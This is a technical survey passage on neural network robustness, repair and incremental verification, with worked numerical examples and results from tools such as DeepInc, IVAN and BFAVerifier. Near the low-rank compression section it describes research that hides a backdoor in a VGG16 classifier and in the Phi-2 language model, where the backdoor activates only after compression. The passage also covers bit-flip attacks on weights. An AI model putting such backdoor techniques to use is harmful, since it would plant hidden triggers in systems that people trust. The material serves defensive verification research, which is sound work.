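
A repair that works against one kind of perturbation may do little against another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity changes of 4/255 and against L1 changes, which limit the total change but let a few pixels change a lot. They also used small rotations and shifts of the image.

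The network trained against L-infinity changes had an adversarial accuracy of 71.0% when attacked with such changes. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L-infinity and L1 changes for each image, and to 8.7% when the attacker could choose between L-infinity changes and rotations. A defender who tested the network only against the attack used in training would greatly overestimate its robustness.

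These figures show how much protection a defender could lose by replacing one defence with another. A network trained against L1 changes kept 66.2% accuracy under that attack, while the L-infinity network kept only about 19%. Tramèr and Boneh trained these networks separately, so retraining one into the other might give a different result. The figures do not show that L-infinity training made the network weaker against the other attacks than an ordinary network. The reported averages imply that its accuracy under rotations alone was about 9%, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network.

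They also proved that the two kinds of robustness can be incompatible. Their example is a task with two classes, +1 and −1, where one strong feature usually equals the class and many weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. A small L-infinity change can shift every weak feature enough to reverse this correlation, but it barely affects the strong feature. An L1 change of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it has almost no effect when spread over all the weak features. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists L-infinity attacks but not L1 attacks, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. For attacks of these sizes, no classifier can have an error below 50% averaged over the two attack types, so none can do better than always giving the same answer.

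The conflict is less extreme on real images. Training on both kinds of attack together gave 61.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could choose either one. With no conflict, the best possible accuracy would have been 66.2%. Joint training against L-infinity changes and rotations reached 65.7%, but accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a weaker version of each in the same image.

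Testing a network again with the attack used in training can also overstate its robustness. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against L-infinity, L1 and L2 changes (L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance). It seemed to resist gradient-based attacks of all three types, but its accuracy was only 52% once they added attacks that need no gradient. The network had learned filters that output zero until a pixel passes a threshold. Below the threshold the gradient is zero, so it gives PGD no direction to follow, but a large enough change to a few pixels still causes an error.

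### Repairing one property while keeping others

Yang and colleagues tested whether a repair preserves other properties. They took five of the ACAS Xu networks that violate Property 2, the rule against giving "clear of conflict" the worst score. They tried to make Property 2 hold without violating Properties 1, 3 and 4 or ten randomly chosen local robustness properties, five with a radius of 0.025 and five with a radius of 0.05.

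They call this multi-objective repair. Their method is a version of ART that limits how far each weight can move, to 1%, 3% or 5% of its original value. With such a limit, ART's bounds often never prove the property, so training stops when they come close and the incremental solver DeepInc makes the final check. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary ART, with CARE, which looks for the weights responsible for a violation and changes those, and with PRDNN, the tool that implements Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair. Added up over the five networks, their results are:

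| Method | Property 2 holds (of 5) | Properties 1, 3 and 4 hold (of 15) | Robustness properties hold (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 1 | 6, with 3 undecided | 36 |
| PRDNN | 2, with 1 undecided | 5, with 2 undecided | 0 |
| ART | 5 | 15 | 34 |
| Limit of 1% | 0 | 13, with 1 undecided | 35 |
| Limit of 3% | 2, with 2 undecided | 13, with 2 undecided | 37 |
| Limit of 5% | 3 | 14 | 38 |

CARE and PRDNN fixed Property 2 in three cases between them, and in each case at least one of the other three safety properties was false afterwards. PRDNN also left none of the robustness properties intact. Yang and colleagues note that PRDNN's repaired networks are discontinuous. This may be part of the reason, because a jump in the scores close to an input can easily change the predicted class.

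Yang and colleagues conclude that their method, a limited version of ART, is better at preserving properties, especially local robustness. But it preserved only one to four more robustness properties out of 50 than ordinary ART did, and it fixed Property 2 on at most three of the five networks. Ordinary ART fixed Property 2 on all five and kept every other safety property, so it did better in this experiment for a defender who needs Property 2 to hold.

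It is also hard to tell how many robustness properties the repairs broke, because the results do not include the unedited networks and a randomly chosen property may have been false from the start. With the 1% limit, exactly seven out of ten held on every network, which would be a surprising coincidence if the repairs had caused all the failures. There were only five networks, all of the same kind, so the differences between the better methods could easily be due to chance.

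Yang and colleagues limited the weight changes because random edits of up to 5% had changed no verdicts in their tests of DeepInc. But repairs are not random, and Property 1 was false on one network even after a repair with the 1% limit. Katz and colleagues had proved that property on every network where their verifier finished.

### Whether a provable repair needs another check

A repair with a proof needs no further verification of the repaired property if the proof covers the property's whole input set and the network that runs is exactly the one in the proof. ART can cover the whole input set, but a repair of selected inputs or regions usually cannot, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's ACAS Xu experiment shows.

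Property 8 covers a five-dimensional region, but on a network of that size their method could handle only two-dimensional slices of it. They repaired the network on ten slices in 21.2 seconds and proved it correct at every point on them. They contrast this with the several days Goldberger and colleagues spent on three counterexamples, but those days included attempts to verify the property over all five dimensions, which the faster method does not do.

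The repair also worked well outside the slices. It corrected 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples and caused no errors on 5,466 points that had been correct before. But 290 counterexamples remained, so the network still violated Property 8. The proof held only for the ten slices, so a defender could not rely on it for the whole property.

Repairs meant to cover a whole region of inputs can also leave part of it unprotected. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses interval bounds to stop a network treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as gender. The repair extended far beyond the samples it was applied to, but generalised to at most 93.16% of the entire input space.

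A proof of the repaired property also doesn't show whether the network's other properties still hold, unless the defender includes them in the repair. Including them all is often impractical, since a network may need thousands of local robustness properties. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) requires a patch to be small enough that the rest of the safety case still holds. It treats repair as a search for an edit to at most k weights after which no bad input exists. This is probably harder than verification, which searches only for a bad input, but the paper only conjectures the exact difficulty. Limiting k keeps the edit small, but the small classifier of Goldberger and colleagues lost its second class after two weights were changed.

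The same paper points out that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result, so the weights change after the proof. In the two-input network, the repaired output weights are 0.4 and −0.02. Storing that layer in 4 bits gives a step size of about 0.057, so −0.02 rounds to zero. At the corner (1, −1), y is then 0.32, which restores the counterexample that the second round of repair had removed.

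## Bounding in advance what an edit can do

The repair of the two-input network left y only 0.012 below its limit. Rounding then raised y by 0.032, which is more than that margin, so the proof no longer holds. For a classifier, a similar comparison between the margin and the change caused by an edit can show that the edit is harmless.

### The carry-over rule

Suppose a verifier has proved that the margin of f is at least m everywhere in X, and suppose an edit changes each class score by at most d everywhere in X. At any input in X, the correct class's score falls by at most d and every other score rises by at most d, so the margin of the edited network f′ is at least m − 2d. If 2d < m, this margin is positive, and f′ classifies every input in X as f did.

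In the worked example with 101 inputs, the class scores are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(0.5x₁ + g·(z₁ + … + z₁₀₀)). Before the edit, g is zero and the margin is at least 0.4. Raising g to 0.005 changes the second score by at most 0.005·20 = 0.1 and does not change the first. So d is 0.1, and the rule guarantees a margin of at least 0.4 − 2d = 0.2, while the true minimum is 0.3.

The rule can fail to certify a harmless edit. At g = 0.015, 2d is 0.6, so the rule gives no guarantee, although the lowest margin is still 0.1. The rule assumes that both scores move in the harmful direction, but here only one moves. Bounding the change in the margin directly avoids this problem. The margin changes by at most 20g, so the prediction is safe as long as 20g < 0.4, which gives the exact threshold of g = 0.02.

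To use the rule, a defender needs a value for m, and a verifier that stops as soon as it has shown the margin to be positive may not supply a useful one. The value of d also has to hold throughout X. In this example, d measured on clean data would be zero for every g, including those that break the property.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Computing the output range of each network separately and subtracting can badly overestimate d, because it compares the highest output of one network with the lowest output of the other, even if they occur at different inputs. Two identical networks would seem to differ by the full width of their output range.

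Differential verification bounds the difference itself, layer by layer. Let z be the list of values entering a layer in the old network and z + δ the list in the new one, and let the edit change the layer's weights from W to W′. The results of the layer then differ by

W′δ + (W′ − W)z

plus any change in the biases. The first term passes on the differences from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the edit in this layer. A ReLU never makes a difference larger, because its slope is at most 1.

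In the two-input network, suppose an edit raises the weight from x₁ to x₄ from 0.8 to 0.82 and the output weight on ReLU(x₄) from 0.6 to 0.61. The value of x₄ changes by 0.02x₁, so x₄ and its ReLU each change by at most 0.02 in either direction. The change in y is then between −0.61·0.02 = −0.0122 and 0.61·0.02 + 0.01·1.6 = 0.0282. Computing the range of y separately for the original and edited networks and subtracting gives −1.28 to 1.3082, which is about 64 times as wide.

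Paulsen and colleagues introduced this layer-by-layer method in *ReluDiff* (2020). In an example from a follow-up paper, *NeuroDiff* (2020), subtracting separate ranges gives a range of −21.83 to 21.12 for the difference, while ReluDiff gives a narrower range of −3.11 to 2.56.

A defender could also join the two networks into one that outputs their difference and give that to an ordinary verifier, but Paulsen and colleagues explain that this loses precision too. The verifier can track how both networks depend on the same input as long as every ReLU stays on or stays off across X. When a ReLU could be either, the verifier has to approximate it in each network separately and loses part of the connection between them.

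ReluDiff has a related weakness, because it often replaces a bound that depends on the input with a constant. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, describes how NeuroDiff tightens the result by using finer linear approximations of the differences. DiffRNN handles recurrent networks, which process sequences and use smooth activation functions. It rewrites the difference σ(x′) − σ(x) as σ(x + δ) − σ(x) and computes a box that contains all possible values of the difference.

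These methods try to prove that the outputs of two networks, such as a network and its compressed version, differ by less than some ε everywhere in X. The two networks can still choose different classes where the old network's margin is smaller than 2ε. Proving that they always agree also requires a margin for the old network, which the carry-over rule adds.

### Proving a property for a range of weights

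Differential verification needs both the original and the edited network, so it can only start after the edit. A verifier can work in advance by replacing each weight with an interval. Bound propagation then accounts for the worst case over the weights as well as the inputs. If the bounds prove the property, it holds after any edit that keeps every weight within its interval.

In the two-input network, the relaxed property y < 1.3 still holds if each output weight varies by up to 0.005, because the upper bound on y is then 0.405·0.8 + 0.605·1.6 = 1.292. If the weights may vary by 0.01, the bound rises to 1.304 and the proof fails. The margin left by the original proof limits how far the defender can let the weights vary.

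Interval weights also make the bounds looser, because the calculation can use two different values of the same weight at once. Suppose a hidden value is h = w, with w between 0.9 and 1.1, and the class scores are h and 0.5h. The margin is 0.5w, which is at least 0.45. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest possible second score, 0.55, from the lowest possible first score, 0.9, and gives 0.35. In a deep network, many such gaps add up.

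Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, used interval weights for networks that keep learning after deployment. One of their networks predicts how a person will move, and has four layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The property to be checked limits the predicted velocities and accelerations. They updated the network's weights by gradient descent at each of 100 time steps and set the intervals to five times the largest change in one step, which was about 0.0005.

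Verifying the network from scratch took an average of 11.55 seconds per step. Keeping the old division of the input set into cases reduced this to 3.9 seconds, and adding interval weights reduced it to 0.43 seconds. If an update stays within the intervals, the verifier only has to compare the weights, not compute new bounds. The share of inputs that the proofs covered fell slightly, from 93.70% to 93.14%. Every method left more than 6% of the inputs undecided, so none of these runs proved the whole property.

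The speed-up shrinks when the weights change faster, because they leave their intervals sooner and the verifier has to build new ones. The intervals in this experiment were also narrow compared with the changes that common edits make. In a layer whose largest weight is 1, rounding to 8 bits can move a weight by 0.0039, while the intervals here were about 0.0025.

### The smallest edit that changes a prediction

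A defender who uses intervals has to guess a tolerance and see whether the proof succeeds. Other methods calculate how large an edit must be before it can change a prediction. Zhang and colleagues describe an early one by Weng and colleagues (2020), which treats this as an optimisation problem with the same limit on every weight in a layer.

Evans and Tanner, in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact formula for edits to a single layer. For one input, let z be the list of values entering the layer and v the smallest change in the layer's result that would tie the top two classes. The smallest edit that does this has size

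‖v‖ / ‖z‖

where ‖v‖ and ‖z‖ are Euclidean lengths, and the size of an edit is the square root of the sum of its squared weight changes. Larger values entering the layer make the network easier to break, because each weight change has more effect.

In the output layer, the smallest change that removes a margin of m lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, so ‖v‖ = m/√2. In the small classifier that Goldberger and colleagues repaired, the values entering the output layer for the input (3, 4) are 0 and 2, and the second class leads by 4. The formula gives 4/(√2·2) = √2. Their repair changed two weights by 1 each, an edit of exactly this size.

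For earlier layers, the formula has to trace the required change in the scores back through the later layers, so the theorem assumes that those layers are invertible near their current values. ReLUs often violate this assumption because they map every negative input to zero.

Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a small five-layer network with invertible activations. The predicted minimum edit size fell from 0.421 in the first layer to about 0.105 in the last two. They trained one layer at a time to change the network's prediction with as small an edit as possible. No edit below the predicted minimum succeeded, and the smallest successful edits, in the last two layers, were about 6% above it.

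Most edits change several layers, and no exact formula is available for those. Evans and Tanner give a more general bound. If L limits how fast the list of scores can change per unit of weight change, an edit Δ can change the prediction only if

m ≤ √2·L·‖Δ‖

This is the carry-over rule with L·‖Δ‖ as the limit on how far the scores can move. The factor is √2 instead of 2 because this limit applies to the Euclidean norm of all the score changes together.

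They applied it to a ResNet18 image classifier that they had trained to misbehave after pruning. For one input, the margin was 2.55 and L was about 564, so an edit smaller than about 0.0032 could not change the prediction. Pruning 10% of the weights stayed below this limit, but pruning 11% exceeded it. The prediction changed at 17%, where the edit was nearly 30 times the limit.

They call 11% a provable threshold under their assumptions, but it is weaker than a proof of local robustness. They estimated L from the slopes of the scores at the original weights, and the slopes could be steeper at nearby weights. The threshold also covers only one input, whereas ruling out a backdoor requires a bound for every input that contains the trigger.

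### Low-rank compression

The effect of low-rank compression on the output layer is easier to calculate. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple matrices σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where σᵢ is the size of each part and the parts run from largest to smallest. The compression keeps the first k parts and discards the rest. For an input that sends the values z into the layer, the lead of one class over another falls by

sₖ = the sum over i > k of σᵢ·(δ·uᵢ)·(vᵢ·z)

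Here δ·uᵢ is the difference between the two classes' entries in uᵢ. Discarding a part has no effect on the lead if that part adds nothing to either class's score for this input (vᵢ·z = 0) or adds the same amount to both (δ·uᵢ = 0). The prediction changes when sₖ exceeds the lead. A defender can check this exactly for a given input and each rival class, without bounds on the rest of the network.

Evans and Tanner showed that an attacker can hide a backdoor in the parts of a network that compression discards. They trained a VGG16 classifier on CIFAR-10 so that a white square would trigger the backdoor only after compression. The classifier assigned the attacker's class to 10.1% of images with the square at the full rank of 10, about what one would expect with ten classes, and to 96.2% at rank 8. Clean accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.1%.

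The attack was less well hidden in Phi-2, a language model. The trigger worked 45.5% of the time before compression and 86% afterwards. Phi-2 does not meet the conditions of the exact formula, so Evans and Tanner used a local approximation to estimate how far it could be compressed. By this estimate, reducing the rank from 2,560 to about 1,900 would leave the outputs on their validation samples unchanged. The more cautious bound based on L gave a rank of about 2,100. They describe the approximation as a tool for finding sensitive layers, not a certificate.

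### Proving a property for every allowed bit flip

Limits on the size of an edit do little against bit flips, because flipping a sign bit changes a weight by far more than the tolerances above. But a flip can produce only a few possible values, and BFAVerifier, the tool by Zhang and colleagues, uses this. It covers attackers who can alter up to k parameters (weights or biases) and flip up to n bits in each.

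The direct approach is to build each altered network and verify it separately. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, so if each is stored in 8 bits, there are 106,440 ways to flip one bit. Allowing up to four flips in one parameter gives about 2.2 million altered networks, and allowing one flip in each of two parameters gives about 5.7 billion. BFAVerifier avoids most of this work by checking many flips together.

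The tool takes one parameter at a time and replaces it with an interval that contains every value the flips could produce. In the 4-bit network from the bit-flip example, a single flip can turn the stored integer −1 into −5, −3, −2 or 7. The tool uses separate intervals for negative and positive values, because a single interval from −5 to 7 would include many values that no flip can produce. For the input (1, 1), every weight in the negative interval keeps y₂ below y₁, so the tool proves those three flips safe together. The positive interval contains only the integer 7, which is the one value that changes the class.

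The tool bounds the outputs with SymPoly, a form of bound propagation that builds on DeepPoly. DeepPoly gives every neuron an upper and a lower bound, each a linear expression in the neurons before it, then substitutes these expressions backwards through the layers to get bounds in terms of the input. SymPoly extends this method to a product w·ReLU(x) where w can lie anywhere in an interval.

If a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (x + 1)/2. Multiplying that output by a weight w between 0 and 1 gives a product between 0 and (x + 1)/2. If w can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the bounds are −(x + 1)/2 and (x + 1)/2, a band twice as wide. This is another reason to treat positive and negative weights separately. Zhang and colleagues also bound the weight and the ReLU together, because bounding the ReLU first and then multiplying gives a looser result.

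If the bounds do not prove the parameter safe, the tool halves the interval and checks each half, down to single values if needed. It checks any remaining parameters exactly by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each possible altered value gets one of these variables, and a constraint requires exactly one of them to equal 1. Other constraints describe the network, the input set and a wrong output. Any solution gives a harmful flip and an input that the altered network misclassifies. If there is no solution, the property holds for every allowed flip.

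Zhang and colleagues compared the interval-based bounding stage with separate DeepPoly checks of every flip. They used 28 networks trained on MNIST digits and sampled up to 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. For 8-bit networks, the separate checks took 488 GPU hours and the bounding stage took 15, a speed-up of about 33 times. For 4-bit networks, the times were 73 and 14 hours, a speed-up of only about 5 times. The gain is smaller because up to four flips can give a 4-bit parameter only 15 altered values, compared with 162 for an 8-bit one. The bounding stage proved safe nearly every parameter that the separate checks did, and a few more.

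They ran the full procedure on smaller sets of networks, with an hour's limit on each task. All these tests let the attacker alter only one parameter, and every property held before the flips. The results include:

| Networks and attack | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 8 bits, up to 1, 2 or 4 flips | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Six small MNIST networks, 8 bits, 1 flip, unaltered images only | 120 | 51 | 69 | 0 |
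| MNIST, 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons, 4 or 8 bits, up to 1, 2 or 4 flips | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| MNIST, 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons, 4 or 8 bits, up to 1, 2 or 4 flips | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

Zhang and colleagues sometimes describe a task as verified when the tool has either proved or disproved the property, so their totals of solved tasks are much higher than the number of proofs. For ACAS Xu, the tool decided 147 of the 165 tasks but proved only 14. In the other 133, changing one parameter was enough to break a property that had held before.

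The bounds showed that between 98% and 99.9% of the ACAS Xu parameters were safe, depending on the property. That was rarely enough for a proof, because an attacker needs only one unsafe parameter, and even 0.1% of 13,305 parameters is 13. A defender could still use the result to decide which parameters to protect. On ACAS Xu, more of the vulnerable parameters were in the early layers.

The results were much better for the larger MNIST networks, with proofs for 85% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more resistant to bit flips, but the results for the small networks do not follow such a simple pattern. The tool proved the property for all 20 images on a network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, but found a harmful flip for every image on a network with five such layers. A few networks, each tested on 20 images, are not enough to separate the effect of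 size from chance differences in training.

The complete procedure also scaled only to networks with 500 hidden neurons, which are tiny by current standards. If the attacker could alter two parameters, the tool would have to check every pair, and Zhang and colleagues leave doing this efficiently to future work. They doubt that proofs are worth seeking for 32-bit floating-point networks, because almost any such network has an exponent bit that does harm when flipped. They consider attacks and tests more informative for these networks.

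### Edits that need no new proof

It would be an overstatement to say that every edit requires a new proof. Some edits change the weights but not the function. If someone swaps two neurons in a hidden layer and moves all their incoming and outgoing connections with them, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. In the two-input network, swapping the hidden neurons gives

x₃ = 0.8x₁ − 0.8x₂
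x₄ = 0.2x₁ − 0.7x₂ − 0.1
y = 0.6·ReLU(x₃) + 0.4·ReLU(x₄)

The output is the same for every input, so every property proved for the old network still holds. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(2x) = 2·ReLU(x). The ParDef defence rearranges and rescales parts of a network in this way.

An owner who compares the weights position by position would see a large edit, though, since the swap changes one weight from 0.2 to 0.8. To recognise the swap as harmless, the owner can instead match the neurons of the first hidden layer by their incoming weights, since the order of the inputs is fixed, then put them back in their old order and continue layer by layer. If all the weights then agree, the edit was only a reordering. This check takes much less computation than a proof, but it establishes equality only in exact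 arithmetic. Floating-point sums can change slightly with the order of their terms, so a property that held by a very small margin could fail on the actual hardware.

Other equivalent networks are harder to recognise. Suppose a defender wants to know whether y ever exceeds 0.3 on X. Adding a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 0.3) produces a network that outputs zero throughout X exactly when y never exceeds 0.3. A program that could always decide quickly whether two networks are equal on X could answer the defender's question by comparing this network with one that always outputs zero. Deciding equivalence is therefore at least as hard as verification in general.

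Some edits change the function only outside X. In the 4-bit network, h₁ is zero for every input within 0.7 of (1, 1), so its outgoing weights can take any value without affecting the robustness proof for that box. The bounds from the old proof show that h₁ is inactive there, so the owner can check such an edit by looking up one number. But the same edit may break a property that covers inputs where h₁ is active, so the owner has to repeat the check for every property that matters.

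An edit inside a proved tolerance also needs no new proof, and comparing each weight with its interval is quick. The comparison has to use the weights from the original proof, not those from the latest update. In the example with 101 inputs, the carry-over rule covers any g below 0.01. Three updates that each raise g by 0.008 would all pass if the owner compared each version with the previous one, but together they bring g to 0.024 and break the property. An edit outside the tolerance may still be harmless, but checking that requires another run of the verifier.

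## Reusing the old proof on the edited network

When an edit exceeds every proved tolerance, the owner has to run the verifier again, but the new run can reuse work from the proof for the unedited network. This is called incremental verification. How much work the new run can reuse depends on which parts of the old proof involve the weights.

### What a finished proof leaves behind

The cases of branch and bound form a tree. The root stands for the whole input set X, each split on a ReLU creates two branches, and the leaves are the cases that the verifier did not split further. In a finished proof, the verifier has assumed for every leaf that some input in it violates the property, and has derived a contradiction.

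The two-input network with y = 0.4·ReLU(x₃) + 0.6·ReLU(x₄) violates the property y < 0.3, so its tree contains a counterexample as well as contradictions:

| Leaf | Result for the original network |
|---|---|
| x₄ ≤ 0, x₃ ≤ 0 | Ruled out, because y is 0 |
| x₄ ≤ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 | Ruled out, because y is at most 0.16 |
| x₄ ≥ 0, x₃ ≤ 0 | Counterexample at (0.675, 0.05) |
| x₄ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 | Not visited |

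The four leaves still cover every input in X after any change of weights, because x₃ is always at least zero or at most zero, and so is x₄. An edit may move an input from one leaf to another, but a verifier that checks all four leaves with the new weights still checks all of X.

The numerical bounds do depend on the weights. The limit of 0.16 in the second leaf comes from the output weight 0.4 and the weights that determine x₃. If an edit doubled that output weight to 0.8, y would be 0.32 at (−1, −1), a point in this leaf, and the contradiction would disappear. The verifier can keep the old splits but has to recompute the bounds.

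### DeepInc step by step

Yang and colleagues built DeepInc on Marabou, a faster successor to Reluplex. Both represent a network as a set of linear equations plus the ReLUs, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u for every variable. A leaf is impossible if one of its equations cannot balance. For an equation xᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ, this happens when

l(xᵢ) > Σ max(aᵢⱼ, 0)·u(xⱼ) + Σ min(aᵢⱼ, 0)·l(xⱼ)

The right-hand side is the largest value that the sum can take. A symmetric condition covers the case where u(xᵢ) is too low. In the second leaf of the table, the equation is y = 0.4x₃. A violation requires y to be at least 0.3, but x₃ is at most 0.4, so 0.4x₃ is at most 0.16.

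An earlier repair of this network lowered the output weight 0.6 to −0.02. DeepInc would re-verify the repaired network as follows:

1. **Recompute the bounds over all of X.** The ranges of x₃ and x₄ stay the same, and plain ranges now limit y to 0.4·0.8 = 0.32. A limit below 0.3 would have proved the property at once, but this one is slightly too high. (DeepInc uses DeepPoly, which can give tighter bounds than plain ranges.)
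2. **Prune the tree.** DeepInc deletes every branch whose assumption contradicts the new bounds. Here both ReLUs can still have either sign, so all four leaves remain. If an edit had instead lowered the constant in x₃ from −0.1 to −1, x₃ would never exceed −0.1, and both leaves with x₃ ≥ 0 would go.
3. **Revisit the leaf with the old counterexample.** In this leaf, y is now −0.02x₄, which is never positive, so it contains no counterexample.
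4. **Visit the leaves that the old run skipped.** DeepInc starts with those that share the most assumptions with the old counterexample's leaf. Only one leaf qualifies here. In it, y = 0.4x₃ − 0.02x₄, which is at most 0.288, so DeepInc rules it out.
5. **Recheck the old contradictions.** Both remaining leaves assume x₄ ≤ 0, so the edited weight multiplies zero. The limits on y are still 0 and 0.16.

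All four leaves are impossible, so the property holds. If a contradiction had failed in the last step, DeepInc would have solved that leaf again, splitting it further if needed.

A smaller edit shows why DeepInc starts from the old counterexample. Lowering the weight 0.6 to 0.59 removes the counterexample at (0.675, 0.05), but the same leaf contains another at (0.7, 0.06), where y is about 0.302, so the search can end without visiting any other leaf. Yang and colleagues tried a slight edit and a larger one on this network, and the searches proceeded in the same two ways.

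Rechecking a contradiction often requires tighter bounds than DeepPoly provides. DeepPoly works forwards through the layers, so the assumption x₄ ≤ 0 does not narrow the range of x₃, which is in the same layer. In the second leaf, this would give an upper bound of 0.8 on x₃ and 0.32 on y, which is too high. DeepInc therefore solves linear programs that include all the assumptions, which lowers the bound on y back to 0.16.

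The full DeepInc algorithm solves two linear programs for each variable in the old contradictory equation and rearranges the new equations into the form the old ones had when the contradiction appeared. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues tightened only the input ranges, which takes ten linear programs per leaf for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and then ran DeepPoly again. They also skipped the rearrangement, because a contradiction usually appeared without it. The experiments therefore mostly test the reuse of old splits and reuse little of the algebra behind the old contradictions.

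### Why the result is still a proof

Yang and colleagues prove that DeepInc is sound and complete. The property holds for the edited network exactly when it holds in every leaf, because the leaves cover X. DeepInc checks an old contradiction before accepting it. It either derives a contradiction from the new weights or solves the leaf with Reluplex's method, which is itself sound and complete. It deletes a branch only when sound bounds show that no input can reach it.

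Mistakes in the old run therefore cannot cause a false proof. If the verifier had wrongly ruled out a leaf for the original network, DeepInc would still check that leaf with the new weights. Someone who tampered with the stored tree could cause a false proof only by leaving part of X uncovered. Checking that every split has two branches with opposite assumptions about the same ReLU would quickly reveal this. Rounding errors in the program are still possible, as with Reluplex.

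### How much time DeepInc saves

Yang and colleagues compared DeepInc with Marabou on five randomly chosen ACAS Xu networks, using Properties 1 to 4 and three local robustness properties. In one set of tests, they changed every weight at random by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5% of its value. In another, they changed a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights by up to 1%, 3% or 5%. DeepInc was faster in 81% of cases, and Marabou's total running time was 2.003 times as long. Both solvers reached the 20,000-second limit once, on the same case.

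DeepInc was about 42 times as fast as Marabou on properties that were false, but only about 1.6 times as fast on properties that held. (These results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports the largest gains on properties that hold.) A search can stop at the first counterexample, while a proof has to deal with every leaf. An owner renewing a proof can therefore expect a speed-up closer to 1.6 times than to 42. The gains were also smaller for local robustness than for Properties 1 to 4.

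Of the leaves that the old run had ruled out, 86% to 89% could be ruled out again without a new search. This share was almost the same for changes of 0.1% and 5%.

DeepInc was sometimes slower than Marabou on a false property, in every case because it started its search in the old counterexample's leaf, which no longer contained a counterexample. When DeepInc was faster, over 90% of the new counterexamples were in the old leaf.

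The slower runs on properties that held are harder to explain. Yang and colleagues attribute them to edits that invalidated old contradictions. But in four of their five groups of tests, the share of leaves that DeepInc could quickly rule out again was at most about five percentage points lower in the slower runs than overall. The gap was large only in the tests that changed every weight by up to 3%, where the share was 66% in the slower runs and 89% overall.

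The verdict did not change in any of these tests, but the edits were random, and targeted edits of the same size can do far more damage. The tests therefore do not show that verdicts would stay the same after an attack, and they probably overstate how much time DeepInc would save after one. When an attack breaks a proved property, DeepInc has no old counterexample to start from, and the new counterexample is in a leaf that the old proof had ruled out.

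### IVAN

If the tree stays the same, starting from the old leaves saves only about half the bounding work. A tree with k leaves has 2k − 1 nodes. A fresh run computes bounds at every node, while a run that starts from the old leaves computes them only at the k leaves. In the example with four ReLUs by Ugare and colleagues, this reduces nine rounds of bounding to five. Their tool, IVAN, is designed to save more by shrinking the tree before reusing it.

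IVAN first measures how much each split helped in the old proof. If the lower bound was b before a split and b₁ and b₂ in the two branches after it, the improvement is

min(b₁ − b, b₂ − b)

The minimum matters because the verifier has to solve both branches. When the improvement is below a chosen threshold, IVAN removes the split, keeps the subtree under the branch whose bound was closer to b, and discards the other subtree.

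IVAN can safely discard half of a tree because the leaves it keeps also lose the assumption made by the removed split. Suppose the old leaves were "A and B", "A and not B", "not A and C" and "not A and not C", where each letter is an assumption about one ReLU. If IVAN removes the split on A and keeps the subtree that splits on B, the new leaves are "B" and "not B", which together still cover every input. These leaves cover more inputs than the old ones and may be harder to prove, so IVAN splits them again if its bounds are not tight enough. In the four-ReLU example, the smaller tree had three leaves, and IVAN completed the proof in three rounds of bounding.

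When IVAN needs new splits, it ranks the ReLUs by combining the verifier's usual score with the average improvement each ReLU gave in the old proof. A ReLU that helped prove the property for the original network is likely to help again.

Ugare and colleagues also give a condition under which the old tree is certain to work without further splits, for edits to the last layer only. Suppose the property requires some quantity, such as 0.3 − y, not to be negative. Let b be the lowest bound on this quantity over all the leaves, ‖c‖ the Euclidean length of the coefficients that the quantity gives to the outputs, and η the greatest Euclidean length of the values entering the last layer. The old tree still proves the property if the size of the edit is at most

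b / (‖c‖·η)

In the repaired two-input network, 0.3 − y is at least 0.012 and ‖c‖ is 1. The values entering the last layer are largest at the corner (1, −1), where they are 0.8 and 1.6, so η is about 1.79 and the limit is about 0.0067. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed one of them by 0.02, three times this limit, and did break the property.

The main tests used networks whose weights Ugare and colleagues had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting again on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu networks, both as geometric means. On ACAS Xu, the tree contained splits of the input ranges instead of ReLUs, so the approach does not depend on one way of splitting. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight in the image classifiers at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's speed relative to a fresh run, so a figure below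 1 means that reuse was slower:

| Network | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random 2% | Random 5% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

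Reuse always saved time after rounding, but less at 8 bits than at 16. With random changes, the percentage at which reuse stopped saving time depended on the network. At 5%, reuse took about 75% longer than a fresh run on the convolutional MNIST network, and at 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. DeepInc could still quickly rule out most old leaves at 5%, but its networks were much smaller, with 300 hidden neurons compared with up to 9,508 here.

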